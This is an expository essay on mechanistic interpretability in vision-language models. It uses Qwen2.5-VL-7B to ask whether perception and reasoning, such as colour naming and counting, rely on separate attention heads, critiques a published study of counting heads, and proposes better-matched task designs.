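# Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models by comparing attention heads and circuits

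## What is being separated, and in what kind of model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can show it an image and ask what colour a car is, how many people are in a street, or what a chart implies about next year's sales. People who build and test these models usually sort such questions into perceptual ones, which ask for something plainly visible, and reasoning ones, which ask for a conclusion that takes some work to reach. Researchers in interpretability (the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs) have started to test whether this division also exists inside the model. They identify the parts of the model that each of two tasks depends on and measure how much the two sets overlap. If the parts used for counting overlapped little with those used for colour naming but heavily with those used for visual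 mathematics, that would suggest that counting belongs with reasoning and colour naming does not.

### From an image to an answer

The running example is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of about seven billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. The example image is a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels with three red triangles, and the two questions about it are what colour the triangles are and how many there are.

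The image first goes to the vision encoder, which turns pixels into vectors. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (576 for this canvas) and represents each as a vector of 1,280 numbers. The encoder has 32 layers with 16 attention heads each, which add information about a patch's surroundings to its vector. A connector, which the Qwen team calls a merger, then joins each group of four neighbouring patches and passes the result through a small two-layer network. This produces one vector of 3,584 numbers per group, the same length as the language model's word vectors. The 576 patches become 144 image tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

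From this point the language backbone, which processes image and text together, handles an image token like any other token's embedding (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). In the triangle example, the backbone receives a general instruction, the 144 image tokens, the tokens of the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. Each layer updates the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each of roughly 152,000 vocabulary entries. If the model answers correctly, "red" gets the highest score for the first question and "three" for the second.

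Each layer of the backbone contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads copy information from some token positions to others. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 heads in each of the model's 28 layers, or 784 in all. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Since MLPs move nothing between positions, information from the image can reach the final position only through heads. That makes heads an obvious place to look, but a study of heads alone leaves out the MLPs, which contain about 530,000 neurons in this backbone.

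A head does its copying in a few steps. It compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at that position and earlier ones, which gives a set of attention weights. It takes the average of the value vectors at those positions, using the weights, and then maps the result back to the full width and adds it to the vector already there. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that one can treat the heads in a layer as independent units whose outputs simply add up. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the total at position $i$ after the last layer is

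$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{28}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{28} a_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}\right)$$

where $x_i^0$ is the vector that enters the backbone, $a_i^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_i^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. This sum is why it makes sense to talk about removing one head: its contribution is a term that one can delete or replace. But the effect of deleting it is usually larger or smaller than the term itself, because a head in layer 20 computes its output from a stream to which the first 19 layers have already added. The heads are also a bit less separate than the figure of 784 implies. The technical report lists only four sets of keys and values per layer, so seven heads share each set.

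Attention in the backbone is causal, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image positions are identical for the colour question and the counting question, as is everything in the vision encoder. The two tasks can diverge only from the question tokens onwards. A head's work at the image positions can still matter for one task and not the other, since later positions may use different parts of what it added. Nearly all overlap studies look only at the backbone, so they leave out any perception that the encoder has already completed.

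The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer model that keeps the same three parts but also feeds features from several layers of the vision encoder into several layers of the backbone, so visual information no longer enters at a single point.

### Circuits and the tools for finding them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim accounts for its behaviour on one task. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest such subset. Their components are whole attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular token position. Many studies identify only part of a circuit. Che and colleagues consider finding a complete circuit intractable in a model of this size, partly because spare heads can take over from damaged ones, so they identify the most important heads without tracing the connections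 between them.

Researchers find out which components matter by altering their outputs and recording how the model's answer changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another. For instance, researchers can record a head's output on a canvas with five triangles, insert it into the run on the canvas with three, and check whether the answer shifts from "three" towards "five". The heads with the largest effects are the critical heads for that task.

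Jaccard similarity between two sets of critical heads is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of twenty heads with ten in common have a Jaccard similarity of 10/30, or 1/3, even though half of each set is shared.

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance on a task that remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Nikankin and colleagues accept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%, and their circuits for visual tasks contain 15% of the model's components on average.

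### Three claims under one question

Saying that a model separates two tasks, such as naming the colour of triangles in an image and counting them, can mean three things. The first is that different components, such as attention heads, do the two tasks. The second is that the model goes through different steps for each task, whichever components carry them out. The third is that the tasks can fail independently, so that some kind of damage would ruin counting but leave colour naming intact. Papers and their readers often conflate these claims, but none of them implies either of the others.

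Nikankin and colleagues give an example of different components performing similar computations. They posed five tasks to three models in two forms, once with an image and once with equivalent text (counting the bananas in a picture, or in a list of words). On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components. They then exchanged sections between the two circuits. Corrected for chance, overlap was 12% in the section that handles the question tokens and 38% in the section that produces the answer, yet exchanging either section did little harm. Overlap was also low in the sections that process the image or the word list, but exchanging those reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components. Low overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether two sets of components do different work. The study compared two forms of the same task rather than two visual tasks,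 but the same ambiguity applies to both kinds of comparison.

Conversely, a head could in principle be on both lists while contributing to different computations. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. A head that copies from the triangles to the end of the question could therefore carry information about colour in one prompt and about number in the other. One would have to test whether particular heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B behave like this.

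Independent failure needs its own evidence. Two tasks might rely on largely different heads but fail together because they share one that both need. They could also share many heads but fail separately, if one task has backups and the other has none. Both tasks also depend on the vision encoder, which is on neither list of heads. An overlap figure is direct evidence only about the claim about components. Testing the other two claims requires further interventions, such as the exchange of sections described above, or damaging one task's heads and then testing the other task.

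### Perception and reasoning as labels

Researchers label tasks as "perception" or "reasoning" before they measure anything, so none of these methods detects either one. The definitions also vary. In *MMBench* (2023), a benchmark for vision-language models, perception is gathering information from the senses and reasoning is drawing conclusions from it. *Lost in Perception* (2026) classes identification as perception and derivation as reasoning. This makes perception rather broad, since it includes recognising which physical principle a diagram depicts.

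Work on attention heads tends to use narrower definitions. In a perceptual task, the model reads off an attribute of one object. In a reasoning task, it has to combine several pieces of visual evidence. Che and colleagues class colour and shape recognition as perception, and counting as reasoning because the model has to tell the objects apart, keep a tally and arrive at a number.

Researchers disagree about whether counting is perception or reasoning. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, lists counting under perception, with existence, position and colour, and puts numerical calculation under cognition. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts "count" under perception and "arithmetic" under reasoning. *MMCOMPOSITION* (2024) has one category for counting perception and another for counting reasoning, with definitions that are hard to tell apart.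 Che and colleagues themselves divide counting in an appendix into a perceptual stage, distinguishing one object from the next, and a reasoning stage, abstracting a number.

I suspect no definition will fix this, because counting covers more than one activity.

People can count three triangles at a glance with hardly any errors, but they become less accurate as the number grows. Che and colleagues report a similar pattern in models. Counting three objects might therefore belong in the same category as naming a colour, while counting nine might not. Colour questions vary in the same way. In one task that Nikankin and colleagues use, the answer is a colour word, but the model must first find the right object by its position among the others.

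The choice of label changes what a result appears to show. Suppose that counting shares many heads with visual mathematics and few with colour naming. If counting is labelled as reasoning, this seems to confirm that perception and reasoning use different parts of the model. If it is labelled as perception, as in *MME*, the same result would mean that a perceptual task shares more heads with a reasoning task than with another perceptual task, which would cast doubt on the division itself.

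Whole tasks also mix perception and reasoning. Huang and colleagues broke 1,340 questions into necessary steps, about four per question, and labelled each step. They labelled 49.71% of the steps as perception, 60.31% as reasoning and 15.30% as knowledge, a total of 125% because some steps have more than one label. A benchmark of "reasoning" questions will therefore involve plenty of perception, and the heads critical for answering them may well include some that do perceptual work.

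### Why anyone wants the answer

One reason to separate perception from reasoning is to diagnose errors. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with figures, to misread images. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes 67.0% of the errors it analyzes to poor perception. Huang and colleagues found that, across 14 models, perceptual mistakes were the most frequent kind in the written reasoning but rarely led to a wrong answer, while reasoning mistakes were much more strongly associated with one. These findings can both hold, because a very common mistake can account for most failures even if it is usually harmless. The first two papers measure how many wrong answers come from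 perceptual mistakes, whereas Huang and colleagues measured how often each kind of mistake is followed by a wrong answer.

All three analyses rely on the model's written output, which is a limited guide to where an error began. *Lost in Perception* traces cases in which a model misidentifies part of a diagram, applies the wrong physics as a result, and gets the wrong number. If perception and reasoning had known locations inside the model, researchers could check the perception step directly.

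The answer would also help in choosing training data. If counting and visual mathematics share components, training on synthetic images of dots, which are easy to generate, might improve both. Che and colleagues report such gains from training on counting but not from training on colours and shapes. Training objectives raise a similar issue. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* attributes the perceptual errors to an objective that did not encourage the model to ground its answers in the image, and adds a term that does.

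*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests perception and text-only reasoning separately for the same problems. Reinforcement learning reduced perception and reasoning failures together. Many of the remaining errors were on problems where the model passed both separate tests but failed the combined one. Classifying heads only as perception heads or reasoning heads would not obviously account for those errors. They might come from the transfer of information between the image positions and the answer, which attention heads carry out.

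## A leading case: counting, colour naming and their critical heads

Che and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-VL-7B carries a count from the image positions to its answer. They identified the heads that matter for counting, worked out what some of them do, and compared them with the heads that matter for other tasks. Counting shared many heads with mathematics and few with colour naming. They then trained the model on counting alone and on colours and shapes alone, to see which would improve its general reasoning.

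### Dots on a grid

Much of the analysis uses a synthetic dataset called SynDot. Each image is a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels with one to ten black dots, all with a radius of 4 pixels. To place the dots, a program divides the canvas into cells of 28 by 28 pixels, picks some at random, and draws a dot in the centre of each. The dots never overlap, and only their number and layout differ from one image to the next. The model has to answer with an integer.

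The grid's cells match Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image tokens exactly, so every dot falls inside a single token. The backbone therefore receives the dots already separated, and the number of dots equals the number of tokens that contain one. Che and colleagues treat counting as a reasoning task partly because it requires telling objects apart, which the grid makes very easy as a side effect. Their other synthetic dataset, SynPoly, is harder, with coloured polygons of three to six sides at random positions. The unmodified model counts correctly on 76.12% of SynDot images and 53.74% of SynPoly images.

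To find out where the model holds the count, Che and colleagues applied activation patching, layer by layer, to pairs of images with different numbers of dots. They measured how often the answer switched to the other image's count. In the early layers, the image tokens determine the answer. Between about layer 15 and layer 22, the last token of the prompt takes over this role. InternVL-3.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B show the same shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, the image tokens also lose their influence, but the last prompt token doesn't gain it. Che and colleagues suggest that this model never properly developed a mechanism for passing the count on. It gets only 24.07% of SynDot images right, so it may not have a reliable count to pass on.

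Che and colleagues also trained two probes on image tokens from SynDot and real photographs. One predicts whether two tokens belong to the same object. Its performance improves through the early and middle layers and declines in the late ones. The other averages the tokens that lie on objects and predicts how many objects there are. Its accuracy starts low and climbs steeply between layers 15 and 23, which they take as support for the patching result.

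This support is weaker than it looks. The number probe reads the image positions, and the count becomes easy to read there in roughly the same layers where patching shows that those positions stop affecting the answer. Averaging the tokens also discards how many there were, so the probe can work only if the individual tokens already vary with the total.

Other work suggests that they do. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that individual visual features encode count information, which researchers can extract and transfer to other contexts. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses synthetic images of Go boards, finds that a linear probe can read quantity from the visual part of a model even for counts well outside the training range. If the same is true of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heads that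 Che and colleagues found may do less counting than their names suggest, and may mostly turn a quantity that is already present into a number word.

### Forty-three heads out of 784

Che and colleagues next gave each of the backbone's 784 heads an importance score for counting on SynDot. They set the threshold at 0.05, and 43 heads (5.5%) passed. They describe the score as the result of ablation in one place and of activation patching in another, and the two methods can rank heads differently. The twentieth-highest score is 0.054, so either the other 23 heads all score between 0.05 and 0.054, or the 43 include heads whose removal helps the model count.

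Importance scores drop quickly across the top twenty heads. Heads 24, 25 and 26 in layer 26 make up 44% of the group's summed importance, and the bottom eight make up 12%. All twenty are in layers 16 to 26.

The top twenty heads also come from only 11 of the backbone's 112 groups of heads that share keys and values. The three leading heads in layer 26 belong to the same group, so they differ only in their queries and in how they write out the result.

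### Reading what a head writes

An importance score doesn't show what a head contributes. To find that out, Che and colleagues developed HeadLens, which translates the output of a single head into words from the model's vocabulary. For head $h$ in layer $l$ the calculation is

$$\text{logits}_{l,h} = U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\!\left(T_l\!\left(W_O^{l,h} z_{l,h}\right)\right), \qquad T_l(x) = A_l x + b_l$$

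Here $z_{l,h}$ is the head's raw output, a vector of 128 numbers. The matrix $W_O^{l,h}$, the head's slice of the layer's output matrix, expands it into the vector of 3,584 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. The translator $T_l$ converts this vector into the form that the last layer uses. RMSNorm rescales the result to a standard size, and $U$, the model's own output matrix, turns it into a logit for each vocabulary entry. Che and colleagues then look at the ten entries with the highest logits.

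Only the translator needs training. For each layer, Che and colleagues fed it the combined attention output of all 28 heads and adjusted $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. They then applied the same translator to each head separately, without further training.

An earlier method, AttentionLens, trains a separate map for every head and bypasses the output matrix, so it can pick up information in a head's raw output that the head never passes on. Che and colleagues compared the two methods on SynPoly and found that the average head matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time under AttentionLens and 15.7% under HeadLens. Under AttentionLens, most heads from layer 14 onwards appeared to encode the answer. Both methods identified the same three heads in layer 26, which makes that finding more credible.

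HeadLens indicates what a head writes but not how much, because RMSNorm removes most of the information about size, so the importance score has to measure that. A head that writes "three" can produce much the same top ten whether its signal is weak or strong. If $b_l$ is large, a head with a weak signal will instead decode to whatever words $b_l$ favours. The translator also learns from images whose correct answer is always a number from one to ten. This pushes it towards turning anything that correlates with the answer into a number word, even if the head encodes something else, such as how much of the canvas is black.

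### What the heads seem to do

Che and colleagues used importance, attention patterns and HeadLens output to distinguish four types of head. Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to the regions containing the objects and decode to words for basic features such as colour and shape. Cross-modal routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, carry information from the image tokens into the text positions. For example, L19H23 (head 23 in layer 19) attends to the objects and, in the case illustrated, has the Chinese character for "three" as its top token. Counting aggregation heads come later, attend less to the image and collect what earlier heads have put into the residual stream. L26H26, the most important head overall, gives the image only 3.4% of its attention, yet its top token is the correct number for 55% of images.

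The last type, awareness heads, has two members. L26H8 decodes to "1" whenever the image contains any object, so Che and colleagues call it an existence detector. L23H19 decodes to numbers mixed with "no" and "unnecessary" when there is one dot, and with Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" when there are many. The researchers interpret this as awareness of difficulty. But difficulty rises with the number of dots in these images, so we can't tell from the words whether the head responds to difficulty or to the number of dots.

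The table gives their measurements for some of the twenty most important heads. The last two columns come from HeadLens.

| Head | Rank | Importance | Attention on image | Share of image attention on dots | Correct number in top ten | Correct number as top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26H26 | 1 | 0.801 | 3.4% | 3.2% | 83% | 55% |
| L26H25 | 3 | 0.716 | 31.4% | 2.3% | 92% | 77% |
| L18H10 | 4 | 0.521 | 93.7% | 12.9% | 13% | 3% |
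| L16H1 | 5 | 0.393 | 90.3% | 26.0% | 10% | 0% |
| L22H13 | 6 | 0.289 | 53.8% | 9.4% | 68% | 48% |
| L22H8 | 9 | 0.198 | 70.8% | 2.4% | 7% | 0% |
| L19H23 | 12 | 0.154 | 53.5% | 10.7% | 30% | 14% |

The heads show a broad division of labour. L18H10 and L16H1 attend almost entirely to the image and rarely decode to the right number, while the heads in layer 26 do the reverse.

The boundary between routing and aggregation is much less clear. In their appendix, Che and colleagues define a routing head as one that gives more than 50% of its attention to the image and doesn't directly encode a number, and an aggregation head as one whose top token is the correct number more than 10% of the time. L19H23, the standard example of a routing head, exceeds both thresholds, as does L22H13. Che and colleagues say that in practice they also considered the other measurements and the lists of decoded words,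 so the labels involve some judgement. The 10% threshold is also low, since with ten equally common counts, a head that always decoded to the same number would be right 10% of the time.

Heads that attend to the image differ in how much of that attention goes to the dots. An average SynDot image has 5.5 dots on 144 tokens, so a head that spread its image attention evenly would put 3.8% of it on the dots. L16H1 puts 26.0% there, about seven times as much. L22H8 gives most of its attention to the image but puts only 2.4% of that on the dots, which is less than it would with an even spread. It might be getting the count from tokens that show blank canvas, but the attention figures can't establish that.

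The visual grounding heads have the weakest link to counting, since none of the top twenty is near layer 1. Che and colleagues infer these heads' role from where they attend and what their outputs decode to.

### From counting to other tasks

Che and colleagues then repeated the search for critical heads on several tasks. They used two counting datasets, SynDot and PixMo-Count (real photographs), and their own test of colour and shape. For spatial relations they used CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. They also included general questions about images and the mathematical problems in MathVista. For each task they ablated one head at a time, replacing its output with its average over the dataset, and kept the twenty heads whose ablation damaged the logits most. They compared these sets using Jaccard similarity.

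Che and colleagues show all the comparisons in a heatmap, but their discussion gives only one figure, which is that counting shares more than 33% of its critical heads with the reasoning-heavy tasks. If this is a Jaccard similarity, at least ten of the twenty heads are shared, whereas a simple third would be about seven. The two kinds of counting overlap strongly, which suggests that the method isn't just detecting peculiarities of black dots on white. Colour naming has "minimal overlap" with the other tasks. Che and colleagues conclude that it relies on pure perception, which early layers largely complete without the deeper reasoning mechanisms.

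The low overlap doesn't establish that much, because colour naming could have its own deep routing heads and its own late heads that write the answer, and still share few heads with counting. Some heads must carry the colour from the image to the final position, and they might do for colour what L19H23 does for number. Knowing which layers contain the twenty colour heads would help test the explanation based on early perception. It becomes more plausible if most of them are in layer 1, and is probably wrong if they are in layers 16 to 26.

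The type of answer each task requires might also explain the pattern. L26H26 writes numbers, so it could matter for counting and for the many MathVista problems with numerical answers, but not for naming colours, regardless of the skills these tasks involve.

Taking exactly twenty heads per task can also lower the overlap artificially. Naming the colour of one large polygon is very easy, and the model might do it almost as well with any single head missing. Most of the differences between heads would then be noise, and a top twenty selected partly by noise will overlap little with any other set. Selecting the colour heads twice, from separate halves of the images, would show how stable the set is.

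### Practising counting, practising colours

The training experiment doesn't depend on the method used to select heads. If counting uses the same mechanisms as other visual reasoning, training a model to count should improve its performance on other tasks, while training it to name colours should not.

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B for two passes through 8,000 synthetic images, half from SynDot and half from SynPoly. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Their full method adds a regularizer, applied in layers 2 and 18 to 22, that penalizes attention for straying from the objects. It is also meant to sharpen the attention of the critical counting heads by multiplying their attention scores before the softmax by $\beta_h = \alpha\gamma_h$, where $\gamma_h$ is the head's importance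 and $\alpha$ is 1.2. With the published importance scores, this multiplier would be below 1 for every head and would flatten the attention, so the importance scores must be rescaled in some way. The headline results also match those of the version that amplifies these heads' outputs in proportion to their importance.

The full method raised the model's counting accuracy from 58.79% to 64.15% on PixMo-Count, and from 73.48% to 84.83% on 180 realistic generated images of animals, cars and people. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained only on counts up to ten also improved on images with 11 to 20 dots, from 35.00% to 48.16%, so it had learned more than just those ten answers.

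The three general benchmarks were MMMU (university-level questions from many subjects), RealWorldQA (practical questions about real scenes) and MathVista. The full method raised scores on these by an average of 1.54 points. As a control, Che and colleagues trained the same model on 4,960 images of single coloured shapes, with questions about either the colour or the shape. This lowered the average score by about 0.3 points, with or without an attention regularizer.

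| Benchmark | Unmodified model | Counting, fine-tuning only | Counting, full method | Colour and shape, fine-tuning only | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 54.89 | +1.11 | +1.44 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| RealWorldQA | 61.96 | +1.18 | +2.18 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| MathVista | 57.30 | +0.80 | +1.00 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Average | 58.05 | +1.03 | +1.54 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two fine-tuning-only columns, because the full counting method includes interventions that the control lacks. Fine-tuning alone on counting gains 1.03 points, compared with 1.54 for the full method, and the gap between it and the control is about 1.4 points.

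### How good is the control?

The two runs differed in several ways, although Che and colleagues describe them as using the same training pipeline. The counting run used LoRA with a rank of 64 on the attention matrices, while the colour run used a rank of 16 on all linear layers, including the MLPs. If both runs trained only the backbone, each had about 40 million trainable parameters, because the colour run's lower rank offset its larger number of matrices. But three quarters of the colour run's trainable parameters were in the MLPs, whereas all of the counting run's were in attention. The colour run also used 38% fewer images and a different learning-rate schedule.

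A bigger problem is that the colour and shape task was too easy. After training, the model scored 100% on colours and 99.8% on shapes. Before training, it scored 78.1% on shapes overall and 0% on diamonds. If the eight shapes were equally common in the test, diamonds account for 12.5 of the 21.7 points gained. The model probably perceived the diamonds correctly but misnamed them, so much of the improvement may have come from learning vocabulary.

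Once a model answers nearly every training question correctly and with confidence, it learns little from the remaining images. Counting didn't reach that point. After training with the full method, the model still made mistakes on 10.8% of SynDot images and 20.9% of SynPoly images. The experiment therefore compares a difficult task with an easy one as well as a reasoning task with a perceptual one. A better control would be a perceptual task that stays difficult, such as telling apart very similar shades or identifying tiny shapes.

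The gains may also be too small to distinguish from noise. The baseline scores correspond to 494 correct answers out of 900 on MMMU, 474 out of 765 on RealWorldQA and 573 out of 1,000 on MathVista. On benchmarks of this size, the standard error is between 1.6 and 1.8 points for a single score and about 1.0 for the three-benchmark average. The full method answers roughly 40 more of the 2,665 questions correctly.

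These standard errors overstate the uncertainty, because the model answers the same questions before and after training. The uncertainty in the change depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. If one in ten switched, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.6 points. The full gain of 1.54 would then be fairly convincing, and the 1.03 from fine-tuning alone would be suggestive. If one in five switched, the standard error would be about 0.9, and neither gain would be convincing. Che and colleagues average over three training runs, which reduces the error from randomness in training but not the error from using a limited set of questions. They describe the changes in the colour run, including the loss of 0.7 on MathVista, as measurement noise or slight degradation. Fine-tuning on counting gained 0.8 on the same benchmark.

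They also compared values of $\alpha$ on these three benchmarks, which makes the full result slightly optimistic. But the averages for those values differ by less than 0.2 points, so this can't account for much of the gain.

Results from the other models are the best evidence that the effect is real. With the full method, the average rose by 1.93 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.93 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and scores improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the nine gains amount to only one or two questions, and all three models answered the same questions, so the gains aren't independent. Still, noise alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Counting practice seems more likely than not to help, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Che and colleagues report the colour control only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the difference between counting and colour practice has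 less support than the benefit of counting practice itself.

Even a real benefit could have little to do with shared reasoning heads. MathVista and RealWorldQA include counting questions, and practice at counting would help with those directly. Practice at answering with a bare number might help with others. Removing the counting questions from the benchmarks and scoring the rest would show how much of the gain is left. The training also changed the attention matrices in every layer, including hundreds of heads that are on neither the counting list nor the mathematics list. Training only the heads that counting shares with mathematics, and comparing the result with training an equal number of other heads, would test whether the overlap explains the transfer. Results for other pairs of visual tasks would also help, by showing how often practice on one task improves another when their critical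 heads overlap little.

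## Choosing tasks and matched inputs

Two tasks can share heads for reasons unrelated to the skills they require, so interpreting their overlap depends on how the tasks were chosen. Ideally, the tasks differ in only one respect. Che and colleagues compared counting and colour-naming tasks that differed in answer vocabulary, difficulty and images as well as in skill, and any of these differences could have lowered the overlap.

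Nikankin and colleagues came closer to an ideal match when they compared images with text, because only the form of the data changed. Perception and reasoning tasks are harder to match, because turning a colour question into a counting question changes the question and usually the answer. Researchers can still hold most other features constant.

### Features that create or hide overlap

Image style is the easiest feature to control. Che and colleagues' tasks ranged from photographs to plain canvases. A head that helps with photographs could be critical for every task that uses them, which would make those tasks look related. Style also affects accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B counts correctly on 73.22% of the dot images but on 88.79% of the realistic generated ones. Asking both questions about the same images controls for style, and putting the image first keeps the inputs identical until the question.

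Prompt wording matters because some heads respond to the instructions. Che and colleagues' counting prompts end with an instruction to give only a number, and the colour prompts in their training control end with one to give only the colour name. Ablating heads by replacing their output with its average removes part of this problem. If every prompt in a dataset has the same wording, a head that responds only to the wording has the same output for every image, so ablating it changes nothing. This no longer holds for a dataset like MathVista, where the wording varies between problems. A useful check is to write several paraphrases of one task and measure how many heads they share. If two paraphrases of the counting question share only half their heads, we should not expect counting to share more than that with mathematics.

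Many methods score only the first token of the answer, which causes errors when answers are longer than one token. A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits gives 1, 10 and 14 the same first token, so those answers get the same score. These methods also miss any head that matters only for later tokens. The sign of these errors is an overlap that changes when researchers score the whole answer. Nikankin and colleagues avoid them by using only questions with one-word answers.

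A difference in difficulty between two tasks usually hides overlap in the heads they use, because the ranking of heads for a very easy task may be mostly noise. Researchers can adjust most synthetic tasks, for instance by using closer shades or more dots, until the model is about equally accurate on both. They should also repeat the comparison at several levels of difficulty. If counting overlaps with mathematics only when there are seven or more dots, the shared heads may have more to do with hard questions than with counting.

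A model that is always right can lose confidence without making a mistake, so researchers should measure changes in the logits as well as in accuracy. When accuracy is very low, there is hardly any correct behaviour to explain. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) studied BLIP, an early vision-language model that answered only 16.1% of one dataset correctly, under a strict standard that counts a wrong capital letter as an error. They kept only the images that BLIP had answered correctly. This ensures that there is a right answer to disrupt, but it leaves out about five images in six, which the model may handle differently. It's better to choose tasks on which the model is already well above chance, as Nikankin and colleagues did.

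### Heads that write numbers

Shared answer vocabulary is the most serious of these problems for the claim that counting and mathematics use the same reasoning components. Both tasks have numeric answers, so late-layer attention heads that output numbers could produce the overlap by themselves.

Some attention heads seem to specialize in particular kinds of words. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads by approximating each head's output with a few rows of the model's output matrix, where each row corresponds to a vocabulary entry. To find colour heads, they used only the rows for colour words and measured how much of the variation in each head's output those rows explained. They then reversed the sign of the outputs of the 16 highest-scoring heads while LLaVA-NeXT-7B captioned photographs. Colour words almost disappeared, but the captions kept more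 than 80% of their original score for agreement with human descriptions. In one example, a dachshund's pink sweater became just a sweater. The same procedure worked for quantity words.

Image classification gave similar results for numbers. The top heads for handwritten digits overlapped substantially with those for house numbers, and reversing either set also damaged the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numerals. Reversing random heads from the same layers did much less harm. The damage to traffic signs is better evidence than the overlap, which arises partly because Basile and colleagues selected both sets of heads using the names of the digits. These needn't be the same number-writing heads that Che and colleagues describe, which act at the end of the prompt, because Basile and colleagues scored heads by their output at the image positions.

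Number-writing heads could account for nearly all of the reported overlap between counting and mathematics. HeadLens, which translates a head's output into words, gives the correct count as the top word more than 10% of the time for nine of the twenty critical counting heads. If mathematics shared only these nine heads with counting, the Jaccard similarity would be 9/31, or 29%, compared with the reported figure of more than 33%. However, the published figures don't show whether these are the heads that the tasks share.

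This explanation fits the image and text circuits that Nikankin and colleagues compared. Both circuits produced the same answer, and they overlapped most in the section that produces it.

### Separating the skill from the answer

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need a reasoning task whose answer is a colour word and a perceptual task whose answer is a number. The same images could be used for all four combinations of task and answer type. Each image would show several polygons in a few colours, with one large coloured numeral among them.

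| | Answer is a number | Answer is a colour word |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Which numeral is printed? | What colour is the numeral? |
| Reasoning | How many polygons are there? | Which colour do most of the polygons have? |

The printed numeral should never equal the number of polygons, and its colour should never be the most common one, so that the model can't get the right answer by doing the wrong task. All four questions should end with the same instruction to answer in one word. The polygons of the most common colour should often be the smallest, or the model could answer the fourth question by judging which colour covers the most canvas.

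If the explanation is purely about answer vocabulary, tasks will share heads when their answers are the same kind of word. If it is purely about reasoning machinery, the two reasoning tasks will share heads despite their different answers. The most informative comparisons involve counting:

| Counting compared with | Only answer vocabulary matters | Only shared reasoning matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
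| Reading the numeral | High overlap | Low overlap | Intermediate |
| Finding the commonest colour | Low overlap | High overlap | Intermediate |
| Naming the numeral's colour | Low overlap | Low overlap | Low overlap |

With $J$ for Jaccard similarity, two differences summarize the result:

$$\text{effect of vocabulary} = J(\text{count}, \text{read}) - J(\text{count}, \text{name})$$

$$\text{effect of reasoning} = J(\text{count}, \text{commonest}) - J(\text{count}, \text{name})$$

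The comparisons that Che and colleagues emphasize can't separate the two effects, because both explanations predict that counting will overlap heavily with mathematics and little with colour naming.

This design has weaknesses too. Reading a numeral requires reading text, which might use separate heads and lower the overlap with counting. Finding the most common colour requires perceiving colours, so it could overlap with colour naming even if no heads specialize in colour words. The comparisons with counting therefore deserve the most weight. Reporting overlap by layer would also help, because heads that write answers should be concentrated near the end, like the three leading counting heads in layer 26, while shared reasoning should also appear earlier.

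A quicker but less conclusive test would use a yes-or-no format that Che and colleagues used to study the model's uncertainty. They stated a number and asked whether the image contained that many objects. The model still has to count, but it no longer writes a number. If the heads in layer 26 lost their importance under this format while those in layers 16 to 22 kept theirs, the layer 26 heads would appear to be involved in writing the number. The prompt would still contain a number, though, and heads that respond to numbers might react to it.

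### The closest existing test

The closest work to this design so far is on text-only models. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models, with 500 pairs of clean and corrupted inputs per task. They mainly asked whether arithmetic and language use separate circuits, but they also varied the arithmetic tasks in ways relevant to vocabulary.

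The basic task is to complete a sum such as 2 * 1 + 3. A second version changes only the vocabulary, so the model reads "two times one plus three" and answers "five". In another task, the model has to write the expression out in words instead of calculating it, and in the reverse task it turns words into digits. To isolate one part of the computation, a further task has the model identify which term comes first in the order of operations. The remaining tasks are word problems, finding the head word of a phrase within a short sentence, and three purely linguistic tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

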